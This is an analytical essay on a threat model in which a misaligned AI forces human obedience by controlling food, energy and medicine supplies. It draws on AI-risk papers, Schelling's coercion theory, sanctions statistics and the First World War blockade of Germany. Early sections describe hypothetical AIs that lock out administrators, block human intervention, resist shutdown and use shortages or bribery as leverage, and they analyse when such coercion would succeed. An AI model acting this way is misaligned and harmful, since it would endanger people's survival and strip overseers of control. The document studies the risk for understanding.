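# Control of food, energy and medicine supplies as a way for an AI to force people to obey

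## What would it mean for an AI to force obedience by controlling supplies?

Every society depends on a steady supply of food, fuel, electricity, water and medicine, so anyone who can interrupt that supply has power over the people who need it. Armies have used this power in sieges, navies in blockades, and governments through ration cards and gas pipelines. Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence think a capable enough AI system could gain it too. In this scenario, an AI system with its own goals takes control of essential supplies and makes people comply without violence, by creating or threatening shortages.

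Such a system would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding results rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a system can learn to pursue something that merely went together with those results during training. An AI can be misaligned without malice or an inner life. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, since a system may choose harmful actions simply because they improve its chances of completing a task.

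Obedience would help a system like this because, whatever its goal, it will probably do better if it keeps running and has money, energy and computing power. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, credits the point about survival to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes power and resources as "convergent" goals, meaning that systems with very different final aims would have reason to seek them. People would probably try to disable or correct a misaligned system, and according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), this gives the system an incentive to take their power away.

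The AI's demands are fairly easy to guess. Its hardware needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and it would need people to provide them until robots could do all the work. It would also benefit if nobody switched it off, retrained it or built an AI able to compete with it. Strictly speaking, only the demand for work is compellence, which means using threats or harm to make someone do something. Using them to stop people from switching the AI off is deterrence.

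All of this depends on an AI seeking power, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a capable AI need not do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts the general argument but quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not justify near-certainty in either direction, whether that power-seeking AI gravely threatens humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all.

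This scenario depends more than most on how much human labour is still needed. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a misaligned system would find automated factories, vehicles and electrical grids much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human input. While people still drive the lorries and repair the power lines, an AI needs their work, but they can refuse to carry out a cut-off. Once machines do those jobs, the AI can cut off or restore supplies at will, but it has much less use for anyone's obedience. Coercion through supplies makes most sense in between, when software already decides where goods go but people still produce most of them.

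### Three ways to use a shortage

A controller could cut everyone off and wait for them to give in. It could threaten a cut-off and impose it only if people refuse to obey. Or it could supply goods selectively, giving or withholding them by person or place according to conduct or loyalty.

Cutting off everyone requires the least information but does the controller the most harm, since hungry people in cities without electricity cannot run power stations or chip factories. A threat that works has almost no downside for the controller, but people have to believe it, and a system that has never carried one out may have to impose a shortage once to be taken seriously. Selective supply spares the workers the controller needs. However, the controller has to identify each person, know what that person has done, and stop people from passing goods to those who are cut off, which is difficult because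 people share with relatives.

Forcing people to obey by controlling supplies differs from using scarcity to kill them. When Carlsmith lists ways an AI might disempower humanity, he puts attacks on food, water, air and energy beside biological weapons and armed drones. In such an attack, the AI kills people without demanding anything of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want or need; and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Using rations to force obedience would be domination. Causing a blackout without making demands would be incapacitation, which Chin and colleagues argue an AI could bring about through enough disruption, without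 gaining control of anything.

### What researchers have published

Little has been written about this exact scenario, but several works briefly mention parts of it. *AI Deception* counts threats of economic coercion, along with violence, among the forms of "hard power" an AI could use over people. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a classification of risks collected from earlier reviews, has an entry on misaligned AIs that coerce people into handing over resources or weapons, though by persuasion, manipulation and deception. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) notes that people could lose control with little violence if they hand operations over to AI systems and then cannot take them back.

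None of these passages explains how a shortage would make people obey. This may be partly because the wider argument does not depend on such an explanation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls deploying power-seeking AI an unacceptable risk even when nobody can identify specifically how it would gain power.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. Of those 12, four end in human extinction and two involve the disruption of critical national infrastructure. Both infrastructure scenarios come from one blog post, "Not Just Superintelligence", which Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux published on 28 July 2025 in the Substack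 newsletter of the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) at RAND, an American policy research institute.

In the first scenario, AI systems manage electricity grids and use blackouts to balance them. As the gains shrink, the blackouts grow longer and more frequent. Consumers buy batteries, which raises demand, and the AIs respond by taking over power generation and restricting battery production. By 2028, some of the AIs block all human intervention. China accuses the United States of releasing destabilising AI and threatens to intervene. Countries remove AI from their critical infrastructure, and public services get worse amid unrest.

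Stix and colleagues estimate that the electricity shortage in their scenario would cost $2.26 trillion. They assumed that between 5 and 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, and they priced each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. The low case is about 82 million megawatt-hours, or $0.82 trillion (they print "billion", but the multiplication gives trillion). The high case is about 246 million megawatt-hours, or $3.69 trillion, and the $2.26 trillion estimate is the midpoint. The price per megawatt-hour comes from a study of the Texas grid and applies to outages of 8 to 16 hours, so it is a rough guide to three months of shortage on two continents. The estimate covers damage but not obedience, because the AIs in the scenario are optimising the grid and demand nothing of anyone.

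The other scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", comes a little closer. An AI that guards computer networks locks out human administrators, treats attempts to shut it down as threats, and slows hospitals and ports to a crawl. Stix and colleagues estimate its cost at $13.3 trillion by imagining that two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria, had each struck the whole United States. The deprivation follows from a conflict over control, but Kalra and Boudreaux describe the AI as unaware of the harm, and people respond by taking systems offline, slowly and at great expense.

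Two more of the 12 scenarios are relevant, although Stix and colleagues file them under other headings. In a few sentences of a 2022 paper on how AI systems learn the wrong goals, Rohin Shah and colleagues imagine one that steals billions of dollars, bribes people to approve its changes to computer code, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. This is a small-scale case of selective supply, with money as the good withheld. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that people finally shut down, causing decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. Nobody makes threats in that story. The shortage happens because people have come to depend on the machines they switch off.

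The count is low partly because of the method. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their review as too uncertain, and they kept only scenarios whose damage they could estimate in money. A population that gave in quickly and continued to have food might suffer very little damage of that kind.

### Five conditions for obedience

Nobody has worked this scenario through. Controlling supplies can produce useful and lasting obedience only if five conditions hold.

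1. The controller can start and stop the shortage. Stopping matters as much as starting, because a controller that cannot restore supplies has nothing to offer in return for obedience. Electricity may come back with a command. Bread needs farmers, millers and drivers, and after a long enough interruption some of them will have left, fallen ill or died.

2. People know who causes the shortage and what the controller demands. In the grid scenario China blames the United States, and there is no demand for anyone to meet. A misaligned AI faces an awkward choice here, since an open demand tells everyone that it is misaligned and gives them a reason to shut it down. It could act through a company or a government that served as its front, but people would then be weighing the front's demands and the front's promises.

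3. Complying costs people less than holding out. The answer depends on the demand as well as on the hunger. Keeping a data centre supplied with power is a modest price. Giving up for good the ability to correct or replace the system is an enormous one, and people who expect the AI to need them less each year have a reason to resist early.

4. They believe that supplies will return if they comply. This belief is called assurance. It is hard to create when each act of obedience leaves people more dependent, and no court or ally could hold an AI to its word.

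5. The controller can check compliance, and the compliance lasts. A live power line is easy to verify. Secret work on a rival system, or on a way to disable the controller, is much harder to detect. Compliance also differs from loyalty: someone who does what the controller demands without wanting to may work slowly, steal, or stop the moment the pressure lifts.

Evidence for one of these conditions does little to support the others. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that support for one step in a pathway to catastrophe does not carry over to the whole pathway. A demonstration that an AI could black out a city would support the first condition but leave the other four open. The conditions can also work against each other. A harsher shortage makes it harder to hold out, but it also weakens the workers whose labour the controller wants and gives them less reason to trust the controller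 afterwards.

### What past shortages can and cannot show

No AI has ever tried to rule a population through its food or power supply, so the evidence on these conditions has to come from people who did it to other people. The experience of those who went without is the most applicable part of that evidence. People need about the same amount of food whoever withholds it, and whether they hoard or share, queue or riot, does not depend much on who cut off the supply. Their anger might. Populations under blockade have often had a foreign enemy to rally against, and no one knows whether they would rally as readily against a machine.

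The historical comparison is much weaker for those controlling the supplies. States and armies had soldiers to feed, publics to answer to and allies to keep, and they usually stood outside the society they were trying to starve. An AI might operate inside the target's own grid or warehouses, without those burdens but perhaps with weaknesses that no besieging army had.

The historical record is also flawed. Besiegers usually shelled the towns they starved, and blockades ran alongside land wars, so it is difficult to say how much hunger contributed to a surrender. The famous cases overrepresent resistance, because threats that worked before anyone went hungry left little trace, while cities that held out for years were written about at length. In some famines, nobody was trying to extract anything from the people who died, so the death tolls reveal little about coercion. Past cases bear most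 directly on the third and fourth conditions, the harm of holding out and the belief that supplies will return. They bear least on the first, because whether an AI could actually cut off and restore supplies depends on how today's supply systems work.

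## Why would withholding supplies make people obey, and how often has it?

An army can take a town's grain by force, but it needs the townspeople's cooperation if it wants them to open the gates, go back to work or hand over a rebel. The American economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of threats on this difference in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works through what the opponent wants and fears, so it requires a victim who can suffer, expects to suffer more, and can avoid that suffering by giving in.

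Schelling describes a policeman who takes a prisoner to jail using a painful hold that eases whenever the man walks. The policeman could knock him out, but then he would have to carry him. The hold makes the man walk there himself. A shortage can work the same way if it hurts people until they do what the controller demands and then ends.

A bargain is possible only if the controller cares more about what the victims can do for it than about hurting them, and if meeting the demand would harm the victims less than the pain. The historian Tami Davis Biddle observes in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that soldiers tend to dislike this way of thinking because it makes success depend on the enemy's cooperation, however unwilling.

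### Making people act

Schelling coined the word "compellence" in the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, because English had no counterpart to "deterrence". Someone who deters can set up a tripwire and wait, with little further effort unless the other side crosses it, but someone who compels usually has to start doing harm and keep doing it until the other side moves. The demand is also harder to make clear, because an order to go back, unlike an order to stop, raises the question of how far.

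Cutting off supplies avoids some of these difficulties. Schelling writes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force. They turn off the water and electricity, and the tenants leave on their own. A blockade likewise does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so no single act is violent enough to require a response. The blockading side never reaches a clear moment when it must either back down or cause a disaster. As the harm builds up, it seems to come as much from the holdouts' stubbornness as from the blockade.

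His clearest example of success is from June 1945. French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, hoped to annex it, and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Almost everything favoured Truman. One man could order the withdrawal, anyone could see whether the troops had gone, the valley mattered far less to France than its army did, and the French had good reason to expect an ally to resume deliveries once they withdrew.

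Slow pressure also has drawbacks for the side that applies it, which must bear the burden for as long as the target holds out. It needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Pressure that runs on too long may leave the target with nothing to lose. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, until his mate points out that a dead man cannot tell them. Hunger kills more slowly than a knife, but a controller who lets people starve to death can no longer make them obey.

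### The promise inside the threat

A threat includes a promise not to carry it out if people obey. "One more step and I shoot" can stop people only if they believe they won't be shot for standing still. In deterrence, they see that promise kept each day that nobody steps forward and nobody shoots. Compellence, or forcing people to act, is harder because they must act before they find out whether the promise will be kept. People told to move back a mile will wonder whether they will then be told to move back another, and a town that gives up its weapons for bread has no way to enforce the deal afterwards.

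The coercer also has to worry that the target will stop complying once the pressure ends. Schelling says that if the demand takes months to carry out, as with regular tribute or continued good behaviour, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to restart the pressure. But the target has less reason to trust a promise to stop from a controller who can easily start again.

Past sanctions give some support to this emphasis on assurance. Michael Chaitkin examined earlier episodes in detail and found that sanctions typically succeed when they lead to some form of agreement, which requires the two sides to talk. British and American demands for "full compliance" from Iraq instead produced an impasse, because Saddam Hussein believed he could not comply without surrendering power.

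Giving in can also be humiliating, especially under threat. When Fidel Castro turned off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, leaving would have looked like submission. Schelling suggests that if an earthquake had dried up the same supply and bringing water by tanker had seemed too expensive, the Americans might have left without embarrassment. Private or vague demands can reduce the humiliation, though vague ones leave people unsure what would satisfy the coercer.

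### When complying pays

A simple calculation shows how severity and trust combine. The numbers are purely an illustration and describe no real case.

Suppose that a household suffers *h* units of hardship a month and expects the shortage to last *T* months if it refuses. Refusing then costs *h* × *T*. Complying costs *V*, the value of whatever the household gives up, and supplies return at once with probability *q*. If they do not return, the household has paid *V* and goes hungry anyway, so the expected cost of complying is *V* + (1 − *q*) × *h* × *T*. Complying is cheaper than refusing only if:

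*q* × *h* × *T* > *V*

With *h* = 2, *T* = 6 and *V* = 8, a household loses 12 by refusing. A household that is certain supplies will return (*q* = 1) complies, because 12 is greater than 8. A household that thinks the odds are even (*q* = 0.5) refuses, because *qhT* is only 6. The two households are equally hungry and differ only in what they believe. Households switch from refusing to complying when *q* reaches two-thirds.

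The controller could try to make up for the distrust with a harsher shortage. At *q* = 0.5, *h* would have to rise by more than a third, to above about 2.67. But harsher treatment may also reduce trust. If raising *h* to 3 lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.4, the left side is 7.2 and the household still refuses.

The length of a shortage affects people's choice through how much longer they expect it to last, because complying can't undo what they have already suffered. A household that expects rescue after four months has only 8 units of hardship ahead of it, so it gains nothing by complying even if it trusts the controller completely. If the shortage is known to end after six months, a household that has lasted three has less reason to give in than it had at the start. This helps explain why a besieged town might hold out through terrible conditions when it believes a relieving army is coming.

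Real people do not count hardship in units, and *V* changes. It rises when giving in is humiliating, as at Guantánamo, and it may fall if people decide that what they are defending is already lost.

### Hurting people or taking away their means

*Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape, uses that last possibility to distinguish denial from punishment. Punishment increases a population's suffering until it or its leaders give in. Denial removes the target's physical means of getting what it wants, so that holding out becomes pointless. In the calculation above, punishment increases *h*, while denial lowers *V*, because people lose little by giving up an aim they can no longer achieve.

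Pape analysed more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that successful ones attacked the enemy's military strategy rather than its economy, people or leaders. In a later article on a century of air power, he writes that punishment has rarely, if ever, been effective.

A blockade can put pressure on civilians and weaken armies at the same time. It leaves families short of bread and armies short of fuel, and hungry soldiers fight badly whatever they think of the war. An article in The Conversation on food as a weapon describes how it weakens both people's will to fight and their bodies. According to Schelling, it was never quite clear whether the blockades of the American South in the Civil War, or of Germany and its allies in the two world wars, were meant to make war unbearable for civilians or to weaken armies by cutting off their economic support. Governments didn't have to choose between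 these aims as long as they considered both legitimate.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, distinguishes economic sanctions, which seek to change a government's political behaviour by making its country poorer, from economic warfare, which seeks to weaken the country's military strength. He measures the first by the loss of national income and the second by the fall in military production. On this view, a blockade can fail as a sanction but succeed as economic warfare, and its supporters may then credit hunger with a surrender caused by a shortage of weapons.

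The same harm can be punishment to one person and denial to another. Schelling notes that Churchill feared Londoners would panic during the German air raids of 1940. The bombs were meant to frighten the people beneath them, but they hurt the government by disrupting transport and keeping workers away. Churchill was never going to give in for fear of a few casualties. Power cuts, such as those caused by Russia's strikes on Ukraine's grid, also work in both ways, because they make homes cold and stop factories.

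Pape's ranking of denial above punishment has critics. A survey of the debate on the American defence website War on the Rocks reports that scholars often found his four categories (punishment, risk, denial and decapitation, meaning attacks on leaders) too mechanistic. An essay on *Bombing to Win* published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for officer education, argues that coercion is supposed to bring surrender before total defeat, so Germany's complete defeat in 1945 was a failure of denial as well as of punishment. The essay credits punishment with ending the war against Japan, citing raids such as the firebombing of Tokyo, which caused an estimated 100,000 civilian casualties.

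It is hard to draw conclusions from Japan's surrender because by August 1945 the country was under blockade, its cities had burned, two of them had been hit by atomic bombs, and it faced invasion. Pape attributes the surrender mainly to Japan's hopeless military position, while Schelling regards the atomic bombs as weapons of terror that worked on the survivors in Tokyo. Evidence from bombing also applies imperfectly to shortages, because a blockading navy can let food ships through the next morning, but a bomber cannot give a family its house back. Those who withhold supplies can therefore make a better offer of relief than those who bomb, provided that the people affected believe it.

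### Why suffering may not reach the people who decide

The household in the calculation suffers the shortage, decides whether to obey and gets the relief. In a country, different people may do each of these. Economic sanctions, as Pape describes them, can persuade a government directly that its aim is not worth the harm. They can also work indirectly, when hardship drives the public to press the government to concede, or to overthrow it. Leaders who do not feel the hardship have little reason to concede unless the people who do feel it can sway or remove them.

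Leaders can often pass the hardship on to people with less power. After Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in 1965, the incomes of black people fell while the standard of living of whites rose. Unskilled workers usually lose most when trade stops, and they tend to have the least political power, so a government can protect its supporters at their expense. Pape suggests that this is harder in very unequal countries, where there is little left to take from the poor. Even an unpopular regime may gain from outside pressure, because people who dislike their rulers may dislike foreign demands more. Denying people food can have the same effect by uniting divided groups, according to The Conversation.

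Schelling warns against treating a government as one frightened person. Changing individual minds may not be enough, because power may have to change hands. He thinks Hitler could not be coerced but some of his generals could, though they lacked the organisation and skill to make their plot succeed. The Japanese surrender of 1945 required changes in who had authority inside the government as well as changes of opinion. Some rulers would lose everything by yielding and save little, and in those cases compliance may take a revolt or an assassination.

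Ordinary people have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a thousand households each face the numbers used above, and supplies return only if all of them comply. If they all do, each loses 8 instead of 12. A household that complies alone loses 20, because it bears the 8 from complying and still suffers the 12 from going without supplies. So each household may sensibly refuse, even though it would gladly comply if it could be sure the others would too. Complying is riskier still if its neighbours or its own government punish people who give in. Selective supply removes part of this obstacle by making each household's food depend on its own conduct.

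A general shortage therefore has to overcome other obstacles besides hunger and distrust. Withholding supplies works best on a small group, or on a leader who feels the loss personally and can order compliance alone. De Gaulle was roughly in the position of such a leader.

### Other reasons for starving people

Many of the people who have died of deliberate hunger were never offered a bargain. Conley and de Waal (2019), in *The purposes of starvation*, describe mass starvation as a process of deprivation that occurs when people stop those they target from reaching the means of sustaining life. They identify nine objectives that it can serve:

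1. extermination or genocide
2. control through weakening a population
3. gaining control of territory
4. flushing out a population
5. punishment
6. taking goods, by extraction or theft
7. extreme exploitation
8. feeding and supplying a war effort
9. the complete transformation of a society

Only in the third and fourth are the victims plainly asked to do something that could end the hunger, which is to surrender or leave. Punishment belongs with them if relief depends on how people behave, but not if people are starved in revenge for what they have already done. Extermination leaves nobody to obey. An army that takes a village's grain to feed itself may not care what the villagers do next, and a population too weak to resist is easier to control whether or not anyone has agreed to anything. Exploitation and the remaking of a society can involve orders backed by hunger, but the hunger may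 also just result from what the rulers take.

Schelling takes an example of the rarer, conditional use from the ancient Greek writer Xenophon. A Persian commander in Asia Minor burned some villages and sent prisoners into the hills with a message for the people who had fled there. If they came down, settled in their houses and submitted, he would spare them. If not, he would burn their villages and crops, and they would die of hunger. He hoped the threat of famine, rather than famine itself, would make them submit.

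The purposes of withholding supplies can interfere with each other. People who suspect that their enemy means to exterminate them have no reason to obey in exchange for supplies they do not expect to receive, so their *q* in the calculation is close to zero. Alex de Waal points out that the legal definition of starvation in the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, covers depriving people of any objects indispensable to their survival, which can include medicine.

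### How often sanctions have worked

Sieges and blockades are too varied, and too mixed up with fighting, to count easily. The best-known statistics concern economic sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, was the first large study of them when it was published in 1985, and its second edition in 1990 covered 115 episodes since 1914.

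Each episode received two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions had contributed. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a "somewhat successful" result to which sanctions had made a "modest" contribution could qualify. Forty episodes succeeded, or about 34 per cent. The rate was 52 per cent for attempts to destabilise a government and 25 per cent for major changes of policy, such as giving up territory.

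Pape re-examined the 40 successes with a stricter test. A case counted only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. Cases of military conquest always failed the test, because a government that fights until its army is beaten has not yielded to economic pressure. His verdicts were as follows.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases | Example |
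|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigeria against Biafra, 1967 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Arab oil embargo against the United States and the Netherlands, 1973 |
| Trade dispute rather than a sanction | 6 | Soviet Union against Finland, 1958 |
| Impossible to decide | 3 | South Africa against Lesotho, 1982 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 | India against Nepal, 1989 |

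Five successes in 115 episodes is 4 per cent. Pape also thought 30 of the episodes did not belong in the dataset, because they were trade disputes, strategic embargoes, wartime economic warfare or duplicates. Without them the rate is 6 per cent (5 in 85), or 9 per cent if the three undecided cases count as successes.

He considered three of the five trivial. The Soviet Union released six British subjects accused of spying, El Salvador agreed not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans, and Canada decided not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. South Korea's cancellation of a nuclear reprocessing plant was more serious, though the reasons for it are unclear.

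The case of Nepal comes closest to a cut in supplies. India partly closed its border with Nepal, which is landlocked, after Nepal bought anti-aircraft guns from China. Thirteen months later, the Nepalese king gave up power to a government that agreed to consult India on defence. But Pape thinks a domestic movement for democracy mattered more than the border closure.

Some of Pape's verdicts are open to dispute. In November 1956, after British and French troops invaded Egypt in the Suez crisis, the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed to buy oil, and Britain and France accepted a ceasefire the same day. The Soviet Union had hinted at a nuclear attack the day before. Pape attributes the ceasefire to the Soviet threat, chiefly because a secret telegram from the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, to President Eisenhower on 7 November discusses the danger of war with the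 Soviet Union but not American economic pressure. Those who attribute it to American pressure rely on the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister. Eden was writing to the man who had applied that pressure, so his silence about it is weaker evidence than Pape suggests.

But changing this verdict would not restore the original figure. Pape attributes seven of the 40 outcomes to a military threat short of conquest. Crediting sanctions with all seven, and with the three undecided cases, would raise the total to only 15 in 115, or 13 per cent. The rest of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions.

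Elliott answered Pape in *International Security* in 1998. According to the summary published with his rejoinder, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, her study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Her question matters to a government that already has an army in the field and wants to know whether a blockade helps. Pape's figure is more relevant to someone who hopes to get obedience from scarcity alone, since most of the successes he removed involved soldiers, coups or no obedience at all.

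Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the data from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* with a different statistical method and reported problems that significantly affected the study's policy recommendations. A chapter in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) observes that both optimists and sceptics cite the dataset in support of their views. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) extended the analysis to 174 episodes in the study's third edition, but adding episodes does not settle what should count as a success.

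### Whether more pain brings more obedience

Few of these episodes deprived anyone of things they needed to live. In 22 of the 40 claimed successes, the target country lost 1 per cent of its national income or less. Many of the cases were only threats to withdraw aid or loans.

Pape tested whether targets that suffered heavier losses were more likely to concede. He divided the 85 valid episodes at a loss of 4.6 per cent of national income, the cutoff most favourable to that idea. Eight targets lost at least that much. Counting undecided cases as successes, two of the eight gave in (25 per cent), compared with five of the other 77 (6 per cent). But those two, Nepal and Lesotho, had lost the least of the eight. The six that lost more all refused to concede to economic pressure, including Iran in the early 1950s (14 per cent) and Rhodesia (13 per cent). A regression found no significant link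 between economic loss and success. With so few successes in the data, it could easily have missed a real link, so it is better evidence against a strong effect than against any effect.

The case in the dataset closest to deliberate mass hunger is Biafra, which tried to break away from Nigeria in 1967. Nigeria blockaded it for nearly three years, and by Pape's figures almost 2 million of its 12 million people starved to death. Biafra fought on until more than 180,000 Nigerian troops cut its territory in half at the end of 1969. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted this as a success for sanctions because Nigeria won, but the blockade failed to make Biafra give in.

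Economic pressure can kill many people without changing a government's mind. Pape cites an estimate from the mid-1990s that as many as 567,000 Iraqi children may have died because of United Nations sanctions, though researchers have since disputed it. *Chokehold on the World*, an essay in The Nation, compares sanctions with sieges and argues that their effects on people are similar even when the intent is very different. Deaths on this scale would not by themselves show that the pressure was working, since a government can let its people suffer for years without giving in.

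Waiting longer does not seem to help either. Sanctions lasted 14 months on average in the eight episodes that Pape accepted as successes or could not decide, and 30 months in the 18 that were settled by force. He infers that sanctions work fairly quickly if they work at all, and that their evident failure often leads the country imposing them to turn to force. But the averages might only reflect that the most stubborn disputes take longest, so they do not show that a particular target that held out past 14 months would never have given in.

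### The threats that never become sanctions

All these counts have the same selection effect as the histories of famous sieges, because a government that gives in at the first threat never appears on a list of sanctions. In terms of the calculation, people comply early when *q* × *h* × *T* is comfortably greater than *V*, so the cases left to study overrepresent people for whom it is not.

Researchers have studied threats of sanctions in disputes over trade and regulation, where threats are easier to observe than in disputes over territory or security. A significant number of attempts at coercion ended at the threat stage, and these brought much larger concessions than the attempts in which sanctions were imposed. Datasets that include only imposed sanctions would therefore understate how often economic pressure works. It is uncertain how far this applies to larger demands. Pape excludes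 trade disputes from his count because a government facing a tariff considers only which choice will make it richer, whereas one facing a political demand has to weigh money against things it may refuse to give up for money.

The success rate of past threats would also be too high for a target picked at random, because governments are more likely to threaten a dependent neighbour than a country that could easily do without their supplies. The count also leaves out threats that governments make and then quietly drop, which are failures. Adding every threat that was never carried out would therefore add failures as well as successes, and the balance between them depends on the kind of dispute.

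Studying landlocked countries could reveal obedience that never leads to a dispute. Nepal and Lesotho are among the few states whose trade depends almost completely on one neighbour, and Pape proposes studying whether countries like them adjust their policies to that neighbour's wishes before it makes any demand. If they do, the power to close a border may have its greatest effect in years when the border stays open, and lists of sanctions would not record that effect.

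## Did the hunger blockade defeat Germany in the First World War?

Germany grew about four-fifths of its own food in 1914, so it was far less dependent on its neighbours than landlocked Nepal. Yet its cities went hungry for most of the First World War while Allied navies cut off its overseas trade, and in November 1918 the monarchy fell and Germany signed an armistice. Many Germans, and many historians since, concluded that hunger had defeated the country.

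### How the blockade worked

Mines, torpedoes and submarines had made it too dangerous for warships to wait outside German ports, so in 1913 the British navy decided on a "distant" blockade. Its ships watched the English Channel and the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. They stopped merchant ships and sent suspicious ones into port. Customs officers there examined the cargo and telegraphed the details to a committee in London, which decided what to release. Within a week of the outbreak of war, the Allies had driven Germany's 1,500 merchant ships off the oceans.

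In autumn 1914 the British government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians, and stopped food only if it was going to the armed forces (Kramer, 2020, *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*). In March 1915, after Germany had declared the seas around Britain a war zone for its submarines, Britain and France banned all goods going to or from Germany. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy in 1914, wrote after the war that the blockade's aim had been to "starve the whole population" into submission, according to the history blog Roads to the Great War (2022).

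For a long time, Germany's trade with neutral countries weakened the blockade. Exports from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million in a year, but exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose by almost exactly the same amount. Dutch farmers sold their own produce to Germany and imported food from overseas to replace it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that without imports from the neutrals Germany would have been defeated in early 1916. Britain persuaded the Dutch to limit food sales to Germany in autumn 1916. The United States entered the war in April 1917 and imposed a nearly total embargo on the Netherlands that July. By 1918, Germany's imports had fallen to a fifth of their pre-war volume.

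### Why Germany ran short of food

A commission of food experts calculated in December 1914 that Germany imported 20 per cent of its calories and 42 per cent of its fats, though other estimates of the imported share of food range from a tenth to a third. By the commission's figure, if all imports had stopped but farms had kept producing as before, Germans would still have had roughly four-fifths of their calories. They ended up with far less, so much of the shortage must have started within Germany.

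Two-thirds of the men who worked on German farms joined the army, which also took many of the horses. In Westphalia, the area planted with wheat fell by 32 per cent over the war and the area under potatoes by 31 per cent, and Kramer sees no reason to think other regions did much better. The blockade and the war together also caused a shortage of fertiliser. The blockade stopped shipments of Chilean saltpetre, which supplied nitrogen for both crops and explosives. German chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from the air, but by the end of 1915 industry could meet only 70 per cent of farmers' needs.

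The government then made the food shortage worse by capping prices, which led farmers to eat more of their produce, feed it to animals or sell it illegally. Farmers also had little reason to sell for money, because factories were making weapons instead of goods that farmers wanted to buy. Roads to the Great War (2019) quotes the economic historian Gerd Hardach, who thought the blockade was not the main cause of the Central Powers' economic decline.

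Kramer goes further and argues that "blockade" is often the wrong word for the loss of German imports, because Germany had gone to war with its main suppliers and they naturally stopped selling to it. This is convincing for Russia, which had supplied a fifth of Germany's imported wheat and much of its animal feed, but less so for the United States, which had supplied about 40 per cent of the imported wheat and stayed neutral until 1917. American farmers would presumably have kept selling if British warships had let them.

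He concludes that the blockade and other economic warfare accounted for at most half of the external causes of the food shortage, and that internal causes probably mattered more. That would make the Allies responsible for no more than about a quarter of the fall in food supplies. Howard, in *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany*, gives them a larger part, saying the blockade contributed greatly to a fall of more than 50 per cent in the Central Powers' food supplies in the last year of the war. No one can divide the blame exactly, because the causes compounded each other. For example, the loss of imports and the shortage of farm workers each made the other harder to offset.

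Germany tried to starve Britain too. Britain grew only 35 per cent of its food, according to Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany During World War 1*, yet it fed itself adequately. In December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff predicted that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to sue for peace after five months. They sank an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months, but Britain kept fighting. It sent merchant ships in convoys with armed escorts, planted more land, rationed food and borrowed heavily from the United States. Holtzendorff forecast the sinkings accurately but misjudged how people and governments would respond.

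### The Turnip Winter

Bad weather ruined much of the potato harvest in 1916, and many farmers in regions with a surplus hoarded their potatoes or fed them to livestock. Townspeople spent the following months, which they called the Turnip Winter, living on swede turnips, a fibrous root normally fed to animals.

| Period | Official daily ration | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1917 | about 1,000 calories, or 40 per cent of pre-war intake | Everyday Lives in War |
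| Summer 1917 | 1,560 calories | Ernest Starling, 1920 |
| Low point in winter | 1,000 calories | Ernest Starling, 1920 |
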